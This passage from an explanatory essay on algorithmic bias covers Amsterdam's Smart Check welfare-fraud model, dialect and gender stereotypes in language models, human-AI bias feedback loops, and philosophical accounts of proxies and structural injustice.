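| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants more harshly by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants more harshly by the other three. As with COMPAS, the city could not satisfy all four measures at once.

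It chose the third, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. This measure is related to the false positive rate by a simple formula, where p is the share of the group whose applications really deserve investigation:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

The percentages in the table imply that p was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14 per cent in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 26 per cent (14/53) for Dutch applicants and 35 per cent (14/40) for the others. The same share of each group would have been wrongly flagged, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged.

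### Changing the weight of past cases

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

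The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. A hypothetical example shows the idea. The data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and caseworkers labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as investigation-worthy. The team multiplies the weight of each case as follows:

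- Western, investigation-worthy: 50/40 = 1.25
- Western, not investigation-worthy: 50/60 = 0.83
- Non-Western, investigation-worthy: 50/60 = 0.83
- Non-Western, not investigation-worthy: 50/40 = 1.25

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to associate signs of a non-Western background with risk. The method does not establish whether the original labels were right. It compensates for caseworkers' bias if they had treated non-Western applicants too harshly, but if the difference between the groups was real, it makes the model less accurate in order to spread its errors across the groups.

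In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for this and learned of it only from Lighthouse Reports. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

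### The claimants' council objects

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But they opposed the project as a whole, and in March 2022 asked the city to end it. They wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

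The city could fairly answer the council's argument about numbers. It could say that caseworkers already read every application for irregularities, so the model would not place anyone new under suspicion, and that Smart Check looked for errors in general, which are more common than fraud. But neither reply addresses the council's more basic objection that such an experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was too much emotion in the group for it ever to approve. Yet its members had the most to lose from a mistake, and the city went ahead without their consent.

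Better procedures might not have gained claimants' trust. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' attitudes, using Smart Check as its example, in which offering people a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. In a reversal of the earlier bias, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

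Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will overestimate how many cases are suspicious in ordinary use. Raising the cut-off would have fixed the excess, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

The pilot's result may be partly due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22 per cent. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If error rates were higher, chance would be a less likely explanation for the same percentage gap. Chance may also have affected the earlier tests in which the reweighted model had looked fair.

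Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The welfare process was still unfair after the city stopped using the model, because applications went back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Still, the decision was sound given the evidence the city had. The model was exposing more people to intrusive investigations and finding hardly any more errors per investigation, so distributing its mistakes more fairly would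 not have justified using it.

After closing the FSV in 2020, the tax authority almost stopped using tips about possible tax fraud, according to later advice from the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), so some real fraud has probably gone unnoticed. The tax authority still uses automated selection, and in August 2025 the data protection authority asked it for a plan to test its selection tools (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). Other governments also score people. Amnesty International (2026) lists systems for detecting benefit fraud in Denmark and for handling residence permits in France.

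De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. Such a model could also be biased and might overlook some groups more than others. But anyone it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary offer of help, whereas Smart Check's mistakes could lead to a home visit.

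## Language models that learn stereotypes from text and pass them on

The Dutch tax authority chose the indicators in its model. A language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other purposes, and nobody decides what it learns from most of that text about women, Black people or old people. Developers later correct some of the results, mainly those that are easy to see.

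### How word prediction picks up associations

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text. Suppose the training text contains "the nurse said that" 1,000 times, followed by "she" 900 times and by "he" 100 times. Training penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If q is the probability it gives to "she", the average penalty is

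−[0.9 × log q + 0.1 × log(1 − q)]

which is smallest when q is 0.9. The best prediction therefore copies the proportions in the text. Those proportions may reflect who works as a nurse, which nurses people write about, or what writers assume about nurses, and nothing in the penalty separates these causes.

Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, an older technique that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published the word-embedding association test. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces it to a psychological test that infers people's associations from their reaction times. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a target word w is

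s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

where cos is the cosine similarity used to compare résumés with job descriptions. In this invented example, A is "he" and "man", and B is "she" and "woman".

| Target word | Average similarity to A | Average similarity to B | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | 0.32 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| programmer (X) | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
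| nurse (Y) | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| teacher (Y) | 0.26 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The average is +0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y, a gap of 0.20. To see whether chance could explain the gap, researchers shuffle the target words between the two sets and count how often a gap at least as large appears. Four words can be split into two pairs in six ways, and only the original split gives a gap of 0.20, so a random split would produce it one time in six. That is weak evidence, but eight words in each set allow 12,870 splits, so a larger test can provide much stronger evidence.

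Caliskan and colleagues used vectors trained on 840 billion words. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes how they measured how close the names of occupations were to women's names and compared the results with US labour statistics. The results closely matched the statistics. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes their conclusion that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

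Associations between groups and occupations are historical bias, because the text correctly records an unequal workforce. But the test cannot show whether other associations are accurate, since labour statistics don't measure traits such as laziness or cleverness. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that the test mixes prejudices people state openly with those they only imply. This difference became important once developers began to remove the openly stated prejudices.

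### What later training leaves in place

Developers filter some abusive material out of the training text. After the first stage of training, they also use human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. A rater who sees an insult to Black people will mark it down. But if a model gives a slightly lower opinion of someone because of how they write, each answer may look reasonable by itself. The rater would have to compare answers about different writers to notice the difference.

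Standard tests can miss the problem for the same reason. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews research in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on tests that mention social groups openly, and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes. It still showed bias on tests of indirect associations, most severely for race. Larger models tended to do worse on these indirect tests than smaller ones.

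### The same sentence in two dialects

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from research on human prejudice, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning. In one pair, the African American English text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the Standard American English text began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers then asked the models what the writer was like.

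They used 2,019 matched pairs of tweets, as well as unmatched tweets in each dialect, and tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For an adjective such as "lazy", the comparison comes down to

average over pairs of log [P("lazy" | African American English text) / P("lazy" | Standard text)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4 per cent after the first text and 0.2 per cent after the second, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. A positive average means the dialect makes the model more likely to produce the word.

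The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' stereotypes. GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The hidden associations were more negative than any stereotypes the earlier studies had recorded, including those from 1933.

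The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports two imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant.

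| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Courts do not decide cases from tweets, so these figures do not predict what would happen if judges used language models. They do show that dialect can change a model's decision when the model has no better evidence. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not explain the results.

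GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, unlike GPT-3. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3 associated them with words such as "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5 associated them with "brilliant" and "imaginative". But the two models' associations with African American English were equally negative. This fits the explanation that raters correct the bias they can see, though the models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

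### Retests in 2026

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) repeated the comparison on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts. The table shows how many percentage points the share of yes answers changed, on average, when the text was in African American English.

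| Question | Difference | Models showing a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg treats all of these answers as stereotypes. The answer about tone is the weakest evidence, because tone depends partly on wording and many people would call the dialect informal. The answers about intelligence and hireability are harder to defend, because both texts make the same points.

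Names had a different effect. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by about 3 points on average. This resembles the later résumé audits, in which many chat models favoured Black applicants. But 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers have focused on discrimination by name in hiring because it is easy to test and attracts public attention. An audit that checked only names and hiring would miss the dialect penalty, or even suggest that Black applicants had an advantage.

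Dialect bias can also depend on whether a model scores texts separately or side by side. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models score the 2,019 matched tweets on 12 traits, first separately and then in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap between dialects, relative to how much it varied from pair to pair, was about 52 per cent larger on average when the tweets were scored in pairs. Employers use models to rank people, so a test that presents one text at a time could underestimate the bias. The effect could be smaller for real applicants, who also differ in their qualifications, because the matched tweets differed in little except dialect. Some other versions of one of the models also did not show the effect consistently.

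Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the side-by-side gap. Earlier research may have found models polite when a question mentioned race because it named a group of people rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of Black people without training them to respect the dialect.

The dialect penalty has therefore persisted across several generations of models, although these studies did not test the newest ones. Kondapally and colleagues used models from 2024, and the most recent models Törnberg used were from 2025.

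### Younger women and older men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) shows that the web does not portray age accurately, even though word associations match labour statistics. The US census finds no systematic age difference between working men and women, but women looked younger than men in about 1.4 million pictures and video clips from five popular websites, including Google and Wikipedia.

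Some of these sources gave celebrities' true ages, so the result does not depend on people misjudging faces. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Celebrities are not representative of the workforce, so the researchers also compared Google's pictures of ordinary occupations with the census. They had to compare by industry because the census does not give age and gender together for each occupation. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older.

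Language models trained on web text had this statistical bias too. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories that were more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories).

The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write and score almost 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. When they gave it a woman's name, it made the applicant on average 1.6 years younger, with 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience, than when they gave it a man's. It scored older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women, but only by about 0.04 points per year on a scale of 1 to 100. Being 30 years older would therefore raise a man's score by about 1.2 points more than a woman's, which would matter only between close competitors. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

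Before any employer sees it, a résumé written by such a model could therefore show less experience than the applicant has. These results date from June 2024, and a newer model might behave differently.

### People who learn a system's bias

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether biased pictures change what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, one group searched Google for pictures of occupations and the other searched for unrelated things such as apples. When people picked a picture of a woman for an occupation, their guesses of its workers' ages were 5.5 years lower than when people picked a picture of a man. Much of this gap probably reflects existing beliefs, because people who searched for unrelated things also guessed younger ages for occupations they thought of as women's work. After allowing for those beliefs, the pictures widened the gap by about 0.8 years.

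In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a machine and back. In their first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was mostly happy or mostly sad. Half the groups were mostly sad, but the participants called 53 per cent of all the groups sad. An image-recognition network trained on their answers called 65 per cent sad.

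Another 50 people then did the task with the network's advice. On each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they received any advice, they called 49.9 per cent of the groups sad. By the last block of trials with the network, they called 61 per cent sad in their first answers, so they had learned the bias and were applying it before they saw the advice on each trial. People who received other people's answers instead showed no such change.

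The network was more influential partly because its bias was larger and partly because people believed it was a machine. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, the share of sad answers reached only 55 per cent. In another task, which used moving dots, advice from an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so people can learn good judgment from a machine as well as bias.

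A third experiment used a social stereotype. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. Men of all races make up about 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States, according to figures the researchers cite. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before and 38 per cent afterwards. The choices of a comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The experiment had 100 participants and did not test how long the effect lasted.

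Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested how people make decisions after an AI system stops advising them. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. The system's advice was usually right but always wrong about samples that were 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. The table shows how often people misjudged those samples in the second and third experiments, which had 199 and 197 participants.

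| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: advice, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: advice, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then advice | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the system kept making its mistakes when they no longer had its help. They also tended to apply its error to new samples that were half dark and half light. Practising alone first did not protect them. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of participants noticed that the advice contained errors.

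Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the second phase was part of the same experiment, so the result does not show that the habit lasts for weeks. A mistake about coloured cells is also different from a social prejudice. People may resist a stereotype they know to be wrong, or accept it more easily because it agrees with what they already think.

Warnings help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), the same researchers found that people picked up less of the bias when told how often the system was wrong than when told how often it was right. A general warning about errors and biases also helped. But in the last of the three experiments, people who received both a warning and advice still made more errors than people who worked alone.

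### When models learn from generated text

Biased people write biased text, which developers may use to train the next model. Models can also learn directly from other models' output, because the web now contains a great deal of it.

The face experiment shows that training can amplify a small imbalance in the data when the system has little else to go on. When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on correct labels but switched enough of them to make 53 per cent sad, its answers were biased by the same 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, again 53 per cent sad, the network called every group sad. The pictures then held no useful information, so the best strategy was always to give the more common answer, which was right 53 per cent of the time. Answering "sad" only 53 per cent of the time would have been right about 50 per cent of the time.

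Generated text can have a similar effect. Suppose human writers refer to an engineer as "he" 60 per cent of the time and as "she" 40 per cent, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Operators often set a language model to favour likelier words to make its writing more predictable. One such setting squares the odds, so a model that learned from these writers would use "he" with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent of the time. If a second model with the same setting learned only from the first model's text, and a third only from the second's, they would use "he" 84 and 96 per cent of the time.

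Fresh human writing limits the growth. If half of every new training set comes from people, the share of "he" in the training text settles at 75 per cent:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%

A model that learns from text with odds of 3 to 1 produces the 90 per cent share because the setting turns those odds into 9 to 1. The bias stops growing but remains well above the level in human writing. If the setting does not change the odds, the expected share stays at 60 per cent.

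This calculation describes hypothetical models. To observe the same process in deployed models, researchers would need to compare successive versions and know how much generated text each had learned from, which developers rarely disclose. Hiring tests also show that stereotypes do not necessarily grow with each generation. Developers intervene, and several newer models favour the groups that older ones rated lower. An unnoticed bias, such as the dialect penalty, is more likely to accumulate because nobody is correcting it.

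Language models may spread bias faster by labelling text than by writing it. Researchers and companies use them to mark texts as toxic, angry or professional, and Törnberg warns that the models' bias then passes into the resulting datasets. He observed biased labels but did not test the reasonable prediction that later systems trained on them become more biased.

### Should a model mirror the world or correct it?

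Developers who want to reduce a bias need to know what fair output would look like. In 2024, an attempted correction failed when Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) uses this episode to argue that over-representing a group can also distort meaning, and that fair representation takes more than maximising diversity.

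In July 2025 a US presidential order required federal agencies to buy only language models that put truth first and stay ideologically neutral. It treated diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. There is a good argument for this position. Someone who asks what German soldiers looked like in 1943 wants an accurate answer. A company that quietly changes the answer to promote its own idea of a better society uses power that nobody gave it, and users may stop trusting its accurate answers too.

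Supporters of correction reply that an uncorrected model is not neutral, because it repeats whatever people happened to put on the web. That material can be wrong about the world, as the pictures are about women's ages. Supporters can also argue that if brief exposure to Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers changes people's judgments, a model that repeats a stereotype helps to maintain it. As with job advertisements, even an accurate average is a poor guide to a particular person.

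The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both should want fewer white men among the financial managers, since 85 per cent overstates their share of that job in the United States. Both should also object when a model rates a writer as less intelligent because of dialect, even though the content is the same, since that is neither accurate nor neutral. They disagree mainly about open requests, such as one for a picture of "an engineer", when most engineers are men. The model has to show somebody, and a realistic mix and an equal mix are both defensible for different purposes. A developer could reasonably let users choose and tell them what the default is.

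### Who could change what

The people who wrote the source text contributed to the bias, but almost none of them controlled how a model would use their writing. Some still deserve criticism for what they wrote. Hofmann and colleagues mention online parodies of Black speech as one likely source of the prejudice.

Those who collect the data have more control. According to research reviewed by Haq and Saldías, African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets, and automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. A filter meant to protect Black people from abuse may therefore remove their own writing. Filtering could even strengthen the stereotype if it removes ordinary examples of the dialect but leaves parodies.

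Model developers choose the data, the raters and the tests. Some also use reward models, programs that score answers in place of human raters, and these often prefer standard English to African American English. Since the dialect study appeared in 2024, no large developer can claim that the problem was unforeseeable. Testing a model with matched sentences takes little effort, but fixing any bias this reveals is harder. When Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give both dialects the same scores, the gap narrowed for some traits and widened for others. It is therefore fair to expect developers to measure the penalty and publish the result before expecting them to remove it. The researchers who studied age and gender similarly object that companies rely too heavily on simple filters (Stanford University, 2025).

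A company that adapts a model for hiring or moderation cannot change the original training text, but it decides whether the model evaluates applicants one at a time or side by side, whether the model scores their writing style, and what warnings staff receive. The company also knows what the decision is for, which the developer may not know.

Individual users can refuse to copy a stereotype into a report or presentation, and they should question a picture that shows only white men. But subtler biases are hard for them to detect. A woman who asks a model for a résumé sees only the one written for her, so she cannot tell that the model would have listed an extra year of experience for a man with the same history.

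## How the cases compare, and explanations that locate bias in society

The seven cases differ in where the bias entered and in how well anyone has shown that it reinforces itself.

| Case | Where bias entered | What carried it forward | Evidence of a feedback loop | Available change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care score | The label: cost stood for need | Enrolment by score, which doctors barely corrected | Inferred: patients who get less care now may cost less later | Predict illness or avoidable cost |
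| US crime forecasts and risk scores | Arrest records that partly reflect police attention | Patrols, bail and sentencing | Simulated | Discount discoveries from heavily patrolled areas; attach milder consequences to a high score |
| UK face matching | Uneven similarity scores, a gallery of custody photographs and a low threshold | Officers who trusted a match | Inferred: a wrongful arrest can add a photograph to the gallery | Raise the threshold or upgrade the software |
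| Automated hiring | Past hiring decisions (Amazon) and associations in text (language models); unproven for Workday | Recruiters who follow advice, and many employers with one tool | Inferred | Choose another label; compare results by job and across employers |
| Facebook advertisements | Predictions of interest, and the price of reaching women | An auction with one winner per view | Inferred | Correct delivery while the advertisement runs |
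| Dutch benefits | A citizenship indicator and records of selective checks | Officials, and rules that turned small errors into large debts | Inferred: investigators documented the steps, not their effect | Remove the indicator, check random samples, soften the repayment rules |
| Language models | Text that people wrote, and later training that missed dialect | Users who absorb the bias, and generated text and labels | Measured in a laboratory between people and an image classifier; inferred for generated text | Test with matched sentences and publish the results |

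Nobody has measured a complete feedback loop in a system in everyday use, so claims that these systems make society steadily more unequal go beyond the evidence, although the simulations show how it could happen.

In four cases (health care, crime, Amazon's tool and Dutch benefits), the label recorded how institutions had treated people, so predicting it more accurately would not have helped. Face matching is the clearest exception, because the right answer is who is in the photograph, and better software narrowed the gap in the laboratory. Leaving out the sensitive trait rarely prevented bias, and the Dutch tax authority included it. In every case somebody could have made a useful change, often an easy one. The hardest biases to remove were the dialect penalty and those in Amsterdam's welfare model, where closing one gap opened another.

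Faulty data can explain many of these cases individually, but not why systems built by different people for different purposes so often disadvantage the same groups. Socially situated accounts try to explain this pattern by locating bias in the relation between a system and its social setting.

### How a harmless rule can produce a stereotype

Gabbrielle Johnson, who defends the neutral definition of bias, argues in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020) that ordinary pattern-finding is enough to produce a stereotype. Suppose a program classifies people as good or bad with computers using only their ages. It finds the five people in its training data who are closest in age to the new person and applies the label that most of them have. For a 70-year-old, the five might be 66, 68, 71, 73 and 75. If four of them are bad with computers, the program classifies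 the 70-year-old as bad with computers too. Nobody wrote a rule about old people, and the same code can tell skis from snowboards by their length and width.

Bad sampling or prejudiced labels could have put this pattern into the training data. The pattern could also be historical bias, which even a careful random sample will contain.

Johnson thinks that people can be biased in the same way. Someone may sincerely believe that older people are as good with computers as anyone, yet rush to help an elderly colleague join a video call, because they are guessing from memories of similar people.

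This leads to what Johnson calls the proxy problem. If the programmer removes age, the program can use a correlated feature, such as trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65. Removing every such feature may leave too little information to make predictions. A philosophy department that hides applicants' names and counts their publications will still disadvantage women, who write 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25 per cent of philosophy faculty. If the department ignores publications, it loses a reasonable sign of ability. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

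Amazon's hiring tool fits this account well, since the models could still use other words after engineers neutralised one. The Dutch citizenship indicator does not fit, because officials deliberately put citizenship into the model and could remove it.

Accuracy and fairness also don't always conflict. The health-care model became both fairer and better at finding illness when researchers changed its label. Johnson allows for this in a footnote, noting that existing standards of accuracy may themselves reflect inequality. The conflict is worst when the label is what the user actually wants to know, as with loan repayment.

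### When is one feature a proxy for another?

Almost everything about a person correlates a little with race or sex, so correlation alone cannot make a feature a proxy. In a second paper, *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), Johnson asks what does make a feature a proxy. Hellman's *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) compares Johnson's answer with two competing ones.

The first rival account, from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, is statistical. They consider a feature a proxy for a protected trait if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with that trait. For example, a life insurer might notice that members of a Facebook support group for a genetic disease make more claims. Membership is a proxy because it predicts claims only by revealing who is likely to carry the gene.

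For Johnson, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against their group, even if the feature and the group are not correlated today.

The other rival, which Hellman finds in US constitutional law, depends on intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans, 97.7 per cent of whom were men, for state jobs. The court held that this was sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

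The table applies all three to Hellman's two main examples and to the verb "executed" from the hiring calculation, where the word was predictive because the managers preferred men.

| Feature | Statistical account | Historical account | Intentional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support group, for a genetic disease | Proxy | Probably not | Not a proxy |
| Zip code, for race, in lending | Not a proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
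| "Executed", for sex, in hiring | Proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |

The zip code fails the statistical test because it also indicates wealth, so it would help predict repayment even among people of the same race. On the intentional account, almost no trained model uses proxies, because nobody tells it to look for them.

Hellman doubts that Johnson can show the historical account to be correct. Johnson tests it against examples that feel morally dubious, but this may reveal which features we ought to treat like race, not which ones are "really" about race. Hellman thinks the important question is which features we ought to treat like race. On this view, calling a feature a proxy means saying that anyone who uses it must meet the same high burden of justification as someone who uses the protected trait, though the use need not be wrong. We therefore cannot settle what a proxy is without first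 deciding what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others.

I find this persuasive, and it means that developers can't determine by computation whether to treat a feature as a proxy, even though they can compute a correlation.

### Does bias belong to people or to places?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human prejudice. Millions of people have taken implicit tests of racial bias, which infer associations from reaction times, and most showed a preference for white people. The usual interpretation is that these people are biased. In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) defend their "bias of crowds" model, in which a score reflects the social environment the person is in. They accept that both interpretations could be partly true.

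The model is meant to explain why individuals' implicit bias scores vary over time more than group averages do. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes a study in which people took an implicit race test twice, two months apart. Their two scores had a correlation of only 0.44, compared with 0.88 for the racial preferences they reported openly, yet the group's average hardly moved. Research reviewed in *Systemic racism* also suggests that regional averages predict racial disparities better than one person's score predicts that person's behaviour.

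Connor and Evers, who criticize the model, prefer the simpler explanation that bias belongs to individuals and the test measures it badly. Suppose each score is a person's stable bias plus random error. A correlation of 0.44 then means that error accounts for 56 per cent of the variation between scores. In the average of 1,000 people, the typical error shrinks by a factor of √1,000, to about 3 per cent of its original size. The average would therefore be stable and a good predictor even if all the bias belonged to individuals, so its stability is not evidence for either view over the other.

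Evidence about places is more useful, but mixed. *Legacies of Hate* reports that regions that relied more on slavery in 1860 have higher implicit bias today, as one would expect from the model. But it also reports that test-takers seem to have had more positive racial attitudes where the Ku Klux Klan had been more active, which is the opposite of what one would expect. People choose to visit the test website, which might distort the sample, but the researchers partly replicated this finding with data that did not depend on such visitors.

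*Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* uses tests of 2.7 million people. Over short periods, changes in a city's social environment came before changes in its residents' bias, which supports the idea that the environment shapes the bias. Over longer periods, each affected the other.

The bias of crowds is a theory about people, but it also fits language models. A model learns from millions of writers, and their combined text can contain a steady association even if few of them are strongly prejudiced. The theory may also explain why correcting one writer, or one user, would change so little. It does not fit job advertising on Facebook, where the price of reaching young women can keep an advertisement from them even if nobody thinks women are unsuitable for the job.

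### Harm from actions that each seem acceptable

The philosopher Iris Marion Young called cases like that one structural injustice. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) retells her example of Sandy, a mother who becomes homeless although no landlord mistreats her. Rents are high, she has to pay a deposit, and she needs a home that is near her work and suitable for her children. Each of these facts can seem innocent, but together they put people in her position at risk of homelessness.

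Lin and Chen count AI bias as one kind of structural injustice. On their definition, it occurs when an AI system and the social conditions around it together make existing inequalities worse. They trace this through the development of medical AI, starting before any data exist. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Places without electronic health records also attract fewer projects. An audit of existing systems will never find this bias, and biased data cannot explain it, because the tools in question were never built.

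Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, uses the same idea to criticize fairness measures. In the paper's example, Mandy, a low-paid single mother, is evicted by her landlord in a city where a technology company's growth has driven up rents. Under public pressure, the company funds cheap loans and makes its lending algorithm satisfy a measure of equal opportunity. Mandy gets the maximum loan but still cannot afford the rent, so she probably ends up deep in debt. Satisfying the measure makes the distribution of loans fair but does not address the cause of her trouble.

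Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, put a related argument into mathematics. Let π be a borrower's probability of repaying on time. An approved borrower who does so gains k in that probability for the next round, and one who pays late loses ck, where c is the severity of the penalty. Anyone the lender refuses stays where they are. The expected change for an approved borrower is

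kπ − ck(1 − π)

If k = 0.1 and c = 2, a borrower with π = 0.9 can expect to gain 0.07 and one with π = 0.7 only 0.01, so the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.26. A borrower with π = 0.6 can expect to lose 0.02. Lowering the cut-off to include that borrower would therefore harm them, while raising it to exclude everyone would leave the gap at 0.20 and help nobody. Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under certain conditions, every cut-off either preserves the inequality or hurts the better-off group without helping the other.

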